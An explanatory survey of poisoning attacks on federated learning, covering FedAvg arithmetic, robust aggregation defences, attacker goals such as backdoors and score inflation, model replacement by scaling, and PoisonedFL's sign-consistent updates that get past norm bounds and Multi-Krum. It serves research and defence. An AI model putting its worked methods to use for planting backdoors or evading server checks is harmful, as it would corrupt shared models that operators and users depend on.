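# Design goals for poisoning attacks on federated learning: effectiveness, low cost on small devices and unchanged model accuracy

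## Federated learning and what a malicious client can change

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or organisations who hold it. A central server sends the current model to participants, called clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns only the resulting change in the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its answers. The server then averages these changes to produce a new version of the model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) named the method and introduced its standard algorithm. The intended use was on phones, because what people type and photograph is good training data but much of it is too private to upload. Google later used federated learning in its Gboard keyboard and Apple in its QuickType keyboard, according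 to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019). The paper also lists proposed uses in reinsurance, drug discovery and medical records.

In federated learning, the server relies on the updates that clients send. A client carries out a poisoning attack by deliberately manipulating its update or the data used to compute it. How much the attack can achieve depends on how the server combines updates and what the server can check.

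### One round, worked by hand

Training proceeds in rounds. Avent and colleagues break a round into five steps:

1. The server picks a set of clients. Phones typically volunteer only while they are idle, charging and on unmetered Wi-Fi.
2. The chosen clients download the current global model and a training program.
3. Each client trains the model on its own data, often for several passes, and computes its local update: the trained parameters minus the ones it downloaded.
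4. The server collects the updates and combines them by an aggregation rule. It may drop stragglers once enough clients have reported.
5. The server applies the combined update to the global model, and the next round starts from the result.

The usual aggregation rule is FedAvg, short for federated averaging, which Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, still describe as the most widely used. It gives each client a weight in proportion to its number of training examples:

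$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Here $w_t$ denotes the global model's parameters at the start of round $t$, $\Delta_k$ is client $k$'s local update, $n_k$ is the number of examples on that client, and $n$ is the total number of examples across all clients in the round.

Take a model with a single parameter, currently 2.0, and three clients.

| Client | Examples | Value after local training | Local update | Weight | Weighted update |
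|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 3.0 | +1.0 | 0.1 | +0.10 |
| B | 300 | 2.5 | +0.5 | 0.3 | +0.15 |
| C | 600 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.6 | −0.30 |

The weighted updates add up to −0.05, so the new global value is 1.95. Client C holds most of the data, so its update outweighs the other two; an unweighted average would have raised the parameter to about 2.33. A real model has millions of parameters, and the server does the same calculation for each.

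The same arithmetic shows how one client can control an average. Suppose client A wants the parameter to end at 5.0. If it knew the other two updates, it would send +31.5, and the server would compute 3.15 + 0.15 − 0.30 = 3.0, the shift A wanted. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that if the server combines updates by any fixed weighted sum, one participant who knows the others' updates can force any result it likes. An ordinary client does not know them, but this matters little when honest updates are small, as they tend to be late in training. If A assumed that B and C would send zero, it would send +30 and the parameter would end at 4.85.

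A malicious client can also manipulate its weight. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a scheme in which each client reports its own example count along with its update. If A claimed 9,100 examples instead of 100, its weight would rise from 0.1 to 0.91.

### What the server cannot see

The server cannot check that count, whether the labels are correct, or whether the client did any training, because the data never leave the client.

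Even the updates are sensitive. Bonawitz and colleagues give the example of a keyboard model in which each word of the vocabulary has a parameter that changes only if the user typed that word, so anyone who reads the update can list the words typed. Their remedy is secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server. FedAvg needs only sums. In the example above, the example counts add up to 1,000, and the updates multiplied by their example counts add up to 100 + 150 − 300 = −50. The server divides −50 by 1,000 and gets −0.05, as before.

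To hide the individual figures, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its figure and the other subtracts. Say A adds 40 and B subtracts it, C adds 15 and A subtracts it, and B adds 70 and C subtracts it. The server then receives 125 from A, 180 from B and −355 from C. It can't work out any client's true figure from these numbers, but they still sum to −50. The full protocol draws the secret numbers from a range wide enough to make each submission look random, and includes extra steps for phones that drop out halfway.

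### Phones and organisations

Practitioners distinguish two settings for federated learning. The figures below come from Avent and colleagues and from *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), a critical review of poisoning research co-written by Google engineers.

| | Cross-device | Cross-silo |
|---|---|---|
| Typical clients | Phones, sensors | Banks, hospitals |
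| Clients in total | Thousands to billions | 2 to about 100 |
| Clients in one round | About 50 to 5,000 | All, or nearly all |
| Rounds per client | Often one at most | Every round |
| Dropouts | 5% or more of a round | Rare |

How often a client takes part greatly affects what an attacker can do with it. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz et al., 2019) describes a realistic phone deployment as having ten million devices or more, with 100 to 1,000 taking part in each round. With ten million devices and 1,000 per round, a given phone has a one in 10,000 chance of selection each time, and over 1,000 rounds it takes part 0.1 times on average. A bank in a consortium of ten takes part in all 1,000. An attacker who controls the bank's client can watch the model develop and adjust the client's behaviour in response, which is impossible with a phone that is selected only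 once.

### What a malicious client sees and controls

In every round it joins, a client receives the full parameters of the global model. It also has its own data and can store earlier versions of the model for comparison. *ACE* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack on the scoring of clients in which the malicious client does not know the other clients' data and cannot alter their updates. The client knows which scoring method the server uses, since servers normally disclose it for transparency, but never learns its own score. An attacker who owns several clients can combine their knowledge and coordinate their updates.

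A client controls everything that happens on its own side. According to *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), this includes the loss function (the measure of error that training tries to reduce), the learning rate, the number of passes over the data, the batch size and the finished update, which a client can corrupt or replace. The server chooses the clients for each round and the aggregation rule.

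Researchers divide attacks by the point at which the attacker interferes. In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the training data, for instance by relabelling pictures of the digit 7 as 1, and the client's ordinary software computes an update from the bad data. In model poisoning, the attacker writes the update directly. Data poisoning requires less access to the device, so one attacker could plausibly reach more clients with it, but its effect is more limited because it can only produce updates that could result from training on real inputs. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this limit with the function that returns the larger of two numbers. Training computes its updates from gradients, and this function's gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1, whatever the data, while a model poisoner can enter a different value, such as 31.5.

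Every data-poisoning attack is equivalent to some model-poisoning attack, because it alters the update the client sends. Avent and colleagues conjectured that the reverse does not hold, which would make model poisoning strictly stronger, but they knew of no formal proof.

### What an attacker may want

A malicious client's simplest aim is to make the global model worse on all inputs, perhaps to hurt a competitor's product. This is called an untargeted attack. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that a loss of a few percentage points may go unnoticed because the operator has no reliable benchmark for how good the model should have been.

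A backdoor attack is narrower than an attack that causes general damage. The attacker wants the model to give a chosen wrong answer on inputs with a certain feature, called the trigger, and to behave normally on all others. The trigger can be a small mark that the attacker adds to a picture, or a feature that occurs naturally. In a common example from the literature, the model labels green cars as birds and all other cars correctly. The line between backdoors and general damage is not sharp. If every input the operator tests happens to contain the trigger, the backdoor amounts to general damage on that test.

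A free-rider sends made-up updates instead of trained ones to get the finished model, or a payment for helping to build it, without doing the work. The incentive is strongest in cross-silo projects, where the participants may be business rivals and each receives the same model regardless of how much it contributed.

Operators have responded to that problem with contribution evaluation, in which the server scores how much each client helped and may divide rewards accordingly. This gives clients a reason to inflate their scores. In a hypothetical example from Xu and colleagues, several banks train a model together and share the profit by score, so a bank with poor data can take money from the others by inflating its score. Some scoring methods rely on what clients report about themselves, which clients can falsify. Others measure how close a client's local model is to the new global model,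 or how much worse the global model would be without that client.

Only the first of these aims requires a worse global model. Attackers with the other aims have reason to preserve its accuracy, and a free-rider or a score-inflater usually wants to use the model afterwards. Xu and colleagues therefore list preserved accuracy as a design goal of their attack, along with effectiveness, low resource use and the ability to work whichever aggregation rule the server chooses.

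### Simple protections on the server

Norm bounding limits the size of each update. If an update's norm (its length as a vector) exceeds a threshold $M$, the server scales the update down until its norm equals $M$. With $M = 2$ in the worked example, client A's update shrinks from +31.5 to +2, and the parameter ends at 2.05 instead of 5.0. Client A still influences the parameter about as much as an honest client with an unusually large update would.

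*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses the trimmed mean for this purpose. For each parameter separately, the server sorts the clients' values, discards a fixed share at the top and at the bottom, and averages the rest. If the values are +31.5, +0.5 and −0.5 and the server cuts one at each end, the result is +0.5. This removes the extreme value, but it also removes the honest update of client C, which holds 600 of the 1,000 examples.

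Multi-Krum scores each update as a whole by its distance from other updates. The server assumes that at most $f$ of the $n$ updates are malicious. An update's score is the sum of its squared distances to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours, and the server averages the updates with the lowest scores. (Krum, the original version, keeps only the update with the lowest score.) Suppose five clients send +31.5, +0.5, +0.2, 0 and −0.5, and the server assumes that at most one is malicious. The +31.5 update scores about 1,941, and each of the others scores less than 1.

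Blanchard and colleagues introduced both rules in 2017, with a guarantee that required $n$ to exceed $2f + 2$, so one attacker required at least five clients. Their Multi-Krum recomputed the scores after each pick. They left open whether the faster variant, which scores once and takes the best $m$, was also robust. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gives the first proof that it is. It measures robustness by the worst-case squared error of the combined update, relative to the spread of the honest updates around their average. No aggregation rule can bring that ratio below $f/(n-2f)$, which is one third for one attacker among five clients. Some manipulation therefore remains possible under any rule, and more becomes possible as honest clients differ more from one another.

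Trimmed means and Multi-Krum need to compare individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) concludes that a server cannot detect anomalous submissions unless the secure aggregation protocol itself includes the check. Norm bounding is easier to combine with secure aggregation, because a client can in principle prove cryptographically that its update is within the bound without revealing it. In 2019, however, Sun and colleagues still considered doing this efficiently an open research problem.

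A held-out validation set avoids the difficulty, because the server needs only the global model to use it. The server keeps some labelled examples out of training and measures the model's accuracy on them, either to warn of a possible attack or, as *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate* (2020) describes, to decide when training can stop. If the server receives individual updates, it can test each client's local model in the same way, and some contribution scores are simply the results of these tests. Clean and representative examples can be hard to obtain, because the system is designed so that the operator does not collect data. A sudden fall in accuracy may reveal an attempt at general damage, but a backdoor leaves accuracy almost unchanged unless the validation set happens to contain the trigger.

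## The three goals and how they fit together

Xu and colleagues designed ACE to raise a malicious client's contribution score, and they set four goals for it before explaining how it works.

| Goal | Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Malicious clients score significantly higher than they would by training honestly | A higher score can bring a larger share of the rewards |
| Efficient | The attack costs little computation and communication, compared with no attack | Clients are often devices with few resources, such as mobile phones and IoT devices |
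| Performance preserving | The final global model performs about as well as it would have without the attack | The attacker's own data are poor, and it wants a good model |
| Aggregation rule independent | The attack works whichever aggregation rule the server uses | Many rules exist, and the attack should apply to a wide range of systems |

An attack's effectiveness, efficiency and performance preservation are all measured against honest training. Independence from the aggregation rule has no such baseline, because it concerns how many systems the attack works on. The other three goals are enough to judge an attack on a single deployment, where the server applies one fixed rule. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) calls an attack aggregation-agnostic if the attacker can design it without knowing the rule. It contrasts such attacks with aggregation-targeted ones, which are easier to build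 because they exploit knowledge of the rule.

The argument for efficiency applies better to phones than to the profit-sharing banks in ACE's example. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe cross-silo clients as large corporations with ample computing resources, and a bank could easily run an attack that needed twice as much computation as honest training. Some scoring methods also suit only small groups. They use the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages a client's effect over every possible combination of the other clients, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of clients. Xu and colleagues use ten clients by default for this reason.

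### One constrained problem

Xu and colleagues also state their attack as an optimisation problem. In each round, the attacker chooses the updates $g_i$ of its malicious clients $M$ to maximise their total score under the server's scoring method $\mathcal{E}$:

$$\max \sum_{i \in M} \mathcal{E}(g_i)$$

Neither cost nor accuracy appears in this formula. The paper deals with them separately, in a complexity analysis and in experiments. Adding them as constraints gives one problem that also covers attackers with other aims:

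$$\max_a \; G(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(a) \le C_0, \qquad A(a) \ge A_0 - \varepsilon$$

Here $a$ is the attack, meaning everything the malicious clients send during training, and $G(a)$ is what the attacker gains over honest participation. $C(a)$ measures the resources each malicious client uses, and $C_0$ measures the resources honest training uses. $A(a)$ is the main-task accuracy of the final global model, $A_0$ is that accuracy without the attack, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest drop in accuracy the attacker can accept. An attack that is independent of the aggregation rule must satisfy the constraints and produce a gain under every rule the server might use.

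The ceiling $C_0$ sets a definite limit on the costs that Xu and colleagues call "small". This limit matters in practice on phones, because the server may drop devices that respond too slowly.

Suppose honest training takes 10 seconds per round and leads to a model with 90% accuracy, and the attacker accepts a loss of one percentage point. It can choose among three invented attacks:

| Attack | Gain in score | Time per round | Final accuracy |
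|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 points | 6 seconds | 89.5% |
| Q | 7 points | 8 seconds | 86% |
| R | 9 points | 25 seconds | 90% |

Only P satisfies both constraints, although it has the smallest gain. If the attacker could accept a loss of five points, it would choose Q. A bank with spare computing power could ignore the time limit and choose R. A ranking of attacks by gain alone is therefore a poor guide to which one a particular attacker would use.

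Other researchers have treated the goals as quantities to trade off. The 2019 survey *Towards Security Threats of Deep Learning Systems* counts time, computation, acquired knowledge and money as costs of an attack. It reports that researchers usually model an attacker who minimises cost while maximising benefit, but it gives no general formula because the importance of each item varies with the scenario. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) write the backdoor attacker's objective as minimising the sum of two errors, one on ordinary inputs and one on inputs with the trigger.

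When the goals are combined in a sum, a large improvement in one term can make up for a loss in the other. A constraint prevents this trade-off, which matters because a backdoor that works every time is still useless if the operator rejects the model. Fenaux and colleagues list preserved accuracy among the attacker's limitations, which is closer to a constraint than their formula is. Constraints also remove the need to decide how many seconds of computing are worth a point of accuracy.

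### Two reasons to preserve accuracy

ACE's attacker preserves the global model's accuracy because it wants to use the model. In work on backdoors, the attacker usually preserves accuracy to stay unnoticed.

*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) identifies accuracy on validation data and weight statistics as two properties of an update that a server could check. In the paper's experiments, a targeted attack without stealth measures never came within 10% of the global model's validation accuracy. The stealthy version also minimises the error on the malicious client's ordinary data, so its validation results resemble an honest client's. *Backdoor Defense in Federated Learning Using Differential Testing and Outlier Detection* (2022) likewise assumes that a backdoor attacker keeps accuracy on clean data high "to pass accuracy check".

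The operator may reject a bad model without suspecting an attack. *SparseFed* (2021) argues that the operator would discard a model that did badly on a private test set. Fenaux and colleagues observe that an attacker cannot exploit a model that nobody deploys.

The accuracy loss $\varepsilon$ that an attacker can accept depends on why it wants to keep the model accurate. If it plans to use the model, only the final model matters, and $\varepsilon$ depends on how much the attacker values accuracy. An attacker that wants to stay unnoticed has to choose $\varepsilon$ based on what the server can detect, and the model must look normal whenever the server checks it.

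A server that inspects individual updates can detect an attack even when the global model stays accurate. *DarkFed* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2024) therefore sets three separate goals for a backdoor attacker: effectiveness, stealthiness and fidelity. Stealthiness means that the malicious updates pass as honest ones, and fidelity means that the global model stays about as accurate on clean inputs as before. *Backdoor Defense in Federated Learning Using Differential Testing and Outlier Detection* uses "stealthiness" for both, so a "stealthy" attack may be one that disguises its updates, preserves the model's accuracy or does both.

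Measured accuracy also depends on which test inputs are included. In *SparseFed*'s experiments, the attacker's 500 chosen inputs came from a test set of 10,000, so a fully successful attack could lower test accuracy by up to five percentage points without harming the model on any other input. The paper also reports the loss on the remaining inputs, which is the better measure of whether the attack preserved performance.

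An attacker may also want a good model for itself but not a good global model. *FedThief* (Zhang and Ye, 2025) describes a client that sends distorted updates to degrade the global model while it builds a better private one from its own data and the global updates it receives. Damaging the shared model helps this client by giving it a competitive advantage. ACE's reason for preserving accuracy therefore applies only to a client that depends on the shared model, such as one with poor data. Each malicious client in FedThief must also keep four models and train two of them on its local data, which is roughly twice the training an honest client does.

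### Which goals apply to which attacker

| Attacker's aim | Gain | Low cost | Accuracy of the global model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted damage | A less accurate global model | Helpful | Preserving it contradicts the aim, unless the damage is kept small |
| Damage plus a better private model | The gap between the private and global models | Sacrificed in FedThief | Preserving it contradicts the aim |
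| Backdoor | The chosen answer on inputs with the trigger | Helpful | Preserved to stay unnoticed |
| Free-riding | The model, or a payment, without the work | The purpose of the attack | Preserved if the free-rider wants the model, otherwise only to avoid discovery |
| Inflated score | A larger reward | A stated goal of ACE | Preserved if the attacker wants the model |

For a free-rider, saving resources is part of the goal as well as a constraint, because a free-rider that used as many resources as an honest client would achieve nothing.

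A backdoor is more useful to an attacker the longer it lasts. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* aims for a backdoor that survives several rounds, but counts an attack as successful if the backdoor works well in even one. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) makes it an explicit goal for the backdoor to persist after the malicious clients stop sending harmful updates.

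The contradiction in the untargeted case follows from the constrained problem. The attacker's gain is the accuracy it destroys, $G(a) = A_0 - A(a)$. The accuracy constraint limits this same difference to at most $\varepsilon$, so if the tolerance is one point, the attack can lower accuracy by at most one point.

Researchers differ on how much damage an attacker could hide. Sun and colleagues consider untargeted attacks easier to detect than backdoors because they reduce overall performance. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, says in its taxonomy of attacks that operators can usually detect untargeted poisoning by monitoring standard performance measures, since it degrades performance so much. Shejwalkar and colleagues expect smaller losses to go unnoticed, such as when a model that should have reached 85% accuracy reaches only 78% to 82%. These positions are compatible, because operators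 can recognize a collapse without knowing what accuracy to expect, but may then miss a loss of three to seven points. Some researchers set no limit on the damage. Mouri and colleagues, for example, define their attacker's goal as causing wrong predictions on a large portion of test inputs.

### Where threat models leave out cost

Researchers usually describe an attacker by its objective, knowledge and capability. In Shejwalkar and colleagues' version, the objective covers whether to disrupt the service or evade detection, which inputs the model should get wrong, and whether the particular wrong answer matters. Knowledge covers the global model and the other clients' data. Capability covers whether the attacker can alter updates or only training data, and whether it acts once or repeatedly.

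Effectiveness and preserved accuracy fit under the objective, and independence from the aggregation rule fits under knowledge. Cost has no obvious place. Capability is the closest match, but it describes what an attacker can reach, not what the attack consumes. Shejwalkar and colleagues discuss expense as a reason why an attacker could control only a small share of phones. NIST classifies attacks by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, with no category for cost. *FLAegis* (2025), a defence paper, also describes its attackers by objective, knowledge and capability.

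The threat models that do mention resource use tend to be vague about it. Mouri and colleagues treat coordination between malicious clients as resource-intensive and design their attack to avoid it. They limit computation only to polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. An attack that kept a phone busy for a day in every round could meet that condition. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* limits each malicious client's computation and communication, but its threat model gives no figures.

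In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) call for threat models based on cost, because evidence from practice suggests that attackers prefer simple tactics. In one case summarised by NIST, the researchers looked at 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain, and found 100 in which attackers had tried to fool it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. They were evading a finished model rather than poisoning one in training, but the case is still a reason to take seriously an attack that needs few resources and is moderately effective.

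### How far defence goals mirror the attacker's

In *FLTrust*, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) propose a defence in which the server collects a clean dataset of about 100 examples and uses it to compute its own update. The server gives more weight to client updates that point in a similar direction to its own, and rescales all client updates to the length of the server's update. The defence has three goals (efficiency, fidelity and robustness), each judged against FedAvg with no attack.

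The defender's efficiency goal closely matches the attacker's. The defence should add no computation or communication, especially for clients, because they often have limited resources. Xu and colleagues give the same reason for limiting the resources their attack uses.

A defence has fidelity if it doesn't reduce accuracy when nobody attacks. The attacker's similar goal, performance preservation, concerns accuracy during an attack. A defence can fail on fidelity by discarding too many honest updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared aggregation rules on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with 1,000 clients. Plain averaging reached 86.6% accuracy and Krum only 46.9%. Cao and colleagues say that the trimmed mean also fails on fidelity, but it matched plain averaging in this comparison, so a rule's fidelity depends on the data and the set-up.

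Robustness requires a model trained under attack to be as accurate as one trained by FedAvg without an attack. For targeted attacks, it also requires that the model be unlikely to give the attacker's chosen answers. For untargeted attacks, robustness is the exact opposite of the attacker's effectiveness. A backdoor attacker and the defender both want an accurate model and conflict only over the chosen answers. ACE's attacker can inflate its score while the model stays accurate and free of backdoors, so a server could meet all three of FLTrust's goals and still reward the wrong clients.

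A defender can also try to make the attacker's own goals incompatible. *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (2023) calls this an adversarial dilemma, in which an attack becomes less effective as it adapts to the defence. Fenaux and colleagues pursue the idea with two defences. Outlier detection catches backdoor updates that lie far from the honest ones, and further training on clean data removes backdoors whose updates lie close to the honest ones. The attacker can succeed only at distances that neither defence covers. The defender also has to preserve accuracy, so it can't remove a backdoor by resetting the model to random weights, which would erase everything the model had learned.

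## How the effectiveness of an attack is measured

Researchers have no single measure of effectiveness because attackers have different goals. When an attacker tries to inflate its contribution score, researchers measure the gain in score or rank. They have experimented longest with untargeted attacks and backdoors, and for both it is difficult to choose the right baseline and decide when to measure.

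### Accuracy loss and attack success rate

Accuracy loss is the main-task accuracy of a model trained without the attack, minus that of a model trained under it. Some papers instead report the testing error rate, which is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model gets wrong. An error rate measured under attack needs a no-attack figure beside it, because a defence can raise the error rate even when nobody attacks. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) gives an example on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Without an attack, the error rate was 2.11% with FedAvg and 4.72% when the server took the median of the clients' values for each parameter. The upper end of the scale also depends on the number of classes, since a model that guesses at random is wrong 90% of the time with ten classes and 99% of the time with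 a hundred.

Small drops in accuracy are hard to tell from noise. *STAIN-FL* (2026) puts the natural fluctuation in accuracy at two to three percentage points when clients hold different kinds of data, so a one-point drop in a single round is weak evidence that an attack has worked.

For a backdoor, the usual measure is the attack success rate:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{triggered test inputs that get the attacker's answer}}{\text{all triggered test inputs}}$$

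If the attacker wants "bird" and the model answers "bird" for 930 of 1,000 triggered pictures, the rate is 93%.

Researchers also need a baseline for this rate. In one experiment in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, a data-poisoning attack that failed completely still scored 10%, because a tenth of the test pictures really were birds. Researchers can avoid this inflated score by leaving birds out of the test.

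Optimised triggers distort the measured success rate more. Some attackers adjust the trigger's pixels until the current global model tends to give the answer they want, and such a trigger can fool even an unpoisoned model. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, reports success rates of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before the malicious clients had sent any poisoned updates. If the rate starts at 60% and rises to 100%, the poisoning accounts for at most 40 percentage points.

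The meaning of a success rate also depends on the test inputs. For its main image experiments, *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* measured success on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of three pictures that the attacker had not trained on. A high score on these shows that the backdoor survives changes of angle and framing, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would treat other pictures of the target, such as green cars in general.

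### Dilution and scaling

Averaging weakens any single client's influence. Suppose ten clients with equal weight take part in a round, and an attacker uses one of them to try to raise a parameter by 1.0. If that client sends +1.0 and the others send zero, the parameter rises by only 0.1. Honest clients may also send negative updates, because their data fit the old value better. The table shows the case where each of the nine sends −0.1.

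| Malicious update | Norm bound | Sum of all ten updates | Change in the parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | None | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 | +0.01 |
| +10 | None | 10 − 0.9 = 9.1 | +0.91 |
| +10 | 2 | 2 − 0.9 = 1.1 | +0.11 |

Like client A in the first worked example, the malicious client can offset the dilution by enlarging its update, here tenfold. The norm bound removes most of this gain, but an update of +2 is still twenty times as large as each honest one.

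### Model replacement and the first single-attacker studies

In 2018 *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* turned this arithmetic into an attack called model replacement. The attacker trains a complete model $X$ that does the ordinary task well and also contains the backdoor. It then submits

$$\tilde{L} = G + \gamma\,(X - G)$$

where $G$ is the current global model and $\gamma$ is the scaling factor. In the paper's version of averaging, the server multiplies the sum of the updates by $\eta/n$, where $n$ is the total number of clients and $\eta$ is a learning rate set by the server. With $\gamma = n/\eta$ the two factors cancel, and the new global model is $X$ plus whatever the honest clients contributed. Late in training those contributions largely cancel one another, so the result is close to $X$.

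The image experiment had 100 clients, ten of them chosen at random in each round, and a scaling factor of 100. One malicious client in one round immediately raised the success rate to almost 100%, with no effect on main-task accuracy. Data poisoning without scaling failed in the same test. When attackers could take part repeatedly, controlling 1% of the clients with model replacement worked as well as controlling 20% with data poisoning. In a second experiment, which trained a word predictor on posts by about 83,000 Reddit users, eight malicious clients achieved an average success rate of 50%.

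*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, from the same year, studied one malicious client among ten, all of which took part in every round. The attacker wanted the model to label one picture of a sandal as a sneaker. With a single picture, a success rate can only be 0% or 100%, so the paper reports the model's confidence in the wrong answer. When the attacker multiplied its update by ten, confidence reached 0.93 in the third round and 0.99 in the fourth. Adding 1,000 mislabelled copies of the picture to the client's training data without scaling the update had no effect. These results show that one client can control one answer, but they are not comparable with a success rate measured over many triggered inputs.

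*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* criticised model replacement, the method in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, because it fails when used before the model has converged. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* responded that the attacker in the other paper had to take part in every round, or the model would stop giving the wrong answer.

Both attacks depended on large updates, which a norm bound limits directly. Dao and colleagues tested a scaled attack in which all the malicious clients act in a single round. On CIFAR-10, its success rate was 99.4% under FedAvg and 0.0% with norm clipping, another name for norm bounding. Clipping had much less effect on attackers that returned over many rounds without scaling, cutting the success rate of a fixed trigger from 58.2% to 48.9%. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* reported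 the same contrast in 2025. Clipping cut the success rate of a scaling attack from 100% to 10.31%, about the level of chance with ten classes, while the paper's own unscaled attack still reached 99.75%.

Researchers now tend to treat model replacement as a historical starting point. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes it as highly effective but less realistic in practical systems. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that a practical attacker should never scale its updates, because scaling can noticeably lower main-task accuracy.

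### How long the effect lasts

A backdoor that works in the round when the attacker inserts it may no longer work a week later, because honest clients keep training and their updates gradually overwrite the parameters that hold it.

How often an attacker takes part can decide whether a backdoor works, as an invented example shows. Suppose a norm bound lets a malicious client raise a parameter by 0.2 each time it takes part, honest updates remove 5% of the accumulated change in every round, and the backdoor works once the change reaches 1.0. A client that takes part in every round reaches 1.0 in six rounds. If it takes part only in every tenth round, about 40% of the accumulated change is lost between its turns, so the total levels off near 0.5 and the backdoor never works.

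How long a backdoor lasts also depends on when it is planted. In the word-prediction experiment in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, backdoors planted very early disappeared quickly because the model was still learning common patterns and honest updates were large. Backdoors planted after about 1,000 rounds, as the model approached convergence, tended to last. In the paper's image experiment, the success rate fell soon after the attack and then rose again without further action by the attacker. The paper's explanation is that the attacker's low learning rate produced a model with few backdoored neighbours, and honest training moved away from it before settling on another model that contained the backdoor.

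Researchers measure persistence in several ways. Dao and colleagues define a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds after the attack stops in which the success rate stays above 50%. *STAIN-FL* counts the rounds until the rate falls below each of five thresholds, from 50% down to 20%, and stays there. It also counts the rounds until the rate stabilizes, as measured by its standard deviation over ten rounds. This second count alone doesn't show whether the backdoor persists, because the rate can stabilize at 90% or at zero.

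Dao and colleagues' results for a fixed trigger on CIFAR-10 show how much these measures can differ. Ten percent of the clients were malicious and could attack for 300 rounds, followed by 300 rounds of honest training.

| Aggregation rule | Average success, last 30 attack rounds | Highest success in any round | Lifespan in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 58.2% | 70.5% | 263 |
| Median | 59.5% | 90.9% | 6 |
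| Robust learning rate | 11.3% | 100.0% | 97 |

FedAvg and the median are equally vulnerable when judged by the attack's average success. The median looks more vulnerable than FedAvg when judged by peak success, but far less vulnerable when judged by lifespan. The robust learning rate, a defence that reverses the direction of suspicious changes, almost stops the attack when judged by average success but fails completely when judged by peak success. The attack's lifespan of 97 rounds under this defence means that its success must have climbed back above 50% after the attackers had stopped.

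### PoisonedFL and the problem of cancellation

An attack's changes to the model can also cancel out across rounds. If the attack raises a parameter by 0.2 in one round and lowers it by 0.2 in the next, the net change is zero. Xie and colleagues found that this often happened in earlier untargeted attacks, because they computed a new harmful update in every round without regard to the previous ones.

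To measure the effect, they counted the share of parameters for which the malicious update changed sign from one round to the next. Random signs would change 50% of the time. The share was always above 35% for MPAF, an attack in which fake clients pull the global model towards a random one. A second attack uses knowledge of the honest updates to push each round's result as far off course as possible. Its share began at about 10%, and the model's error rate was high during that period. The share later rose above 40%, and the model recovered.

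Xie and colleagues designed PoisonedFL to avoid the cancellation. At the start, the attacker randomly assigns each parameter a plus or minus sign, and all its clients push the parameters in those directions until training ends. The total change therefore grows even if a defence weakens each push. Moving a model far enough in a random direction ruins it, so the attacker does not need to know which direction would do the most damage.

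The attacker makes two adjustments to help its updates get past a defence it does not know. It estimates the relative sizes of honest changes from the global model's last change and copies those proportions. It also checks whether its updates are having any effect. If the server had filtered them out, the global model's recent changes would match the signs the attacker chose for about half the parameters. In a model with a million parameters, chance alone would produce more than about 501,200 matches less than 1% of the time. When the count is too low to rule out chance, the attacker makes its next updates smaller.

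The experiments used 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, and a random tenth of all clients took part in each round. The table gives error rates on MNIST.

| Aggregation rule | No attack | MPAF | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 2.11% | 90.04% | 90.02% |
| Norm bound | 2.33% | 31.02% | 90.26% |
| Trimmed mean | 2.14% | 11.27% | 88.73% |
| Multi-Krum | 2.13% | 2.80% | 75.28% |

Consistency across rounds doesn't help against plain FedAvg, because the older attack already reduces the model to guessing. It helps once the server has a defence. A norm bound limits what each malicious client can do in one round, but it doesn't limit the sum of many updates in the same direction.

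Across five datasets and nine aggregation rules, PoisonedFL reduced the model's accuracy to near or below random guessing in 29 of 45 combinations. Its smallest effect was on a dataset of customer purchases under FLAME, a defence that groups similar updates and adds noise. There, the error rate rose from 12.25% to 28.09%. One client in six was fake in these tests, and the attack became weaker as that share fell.

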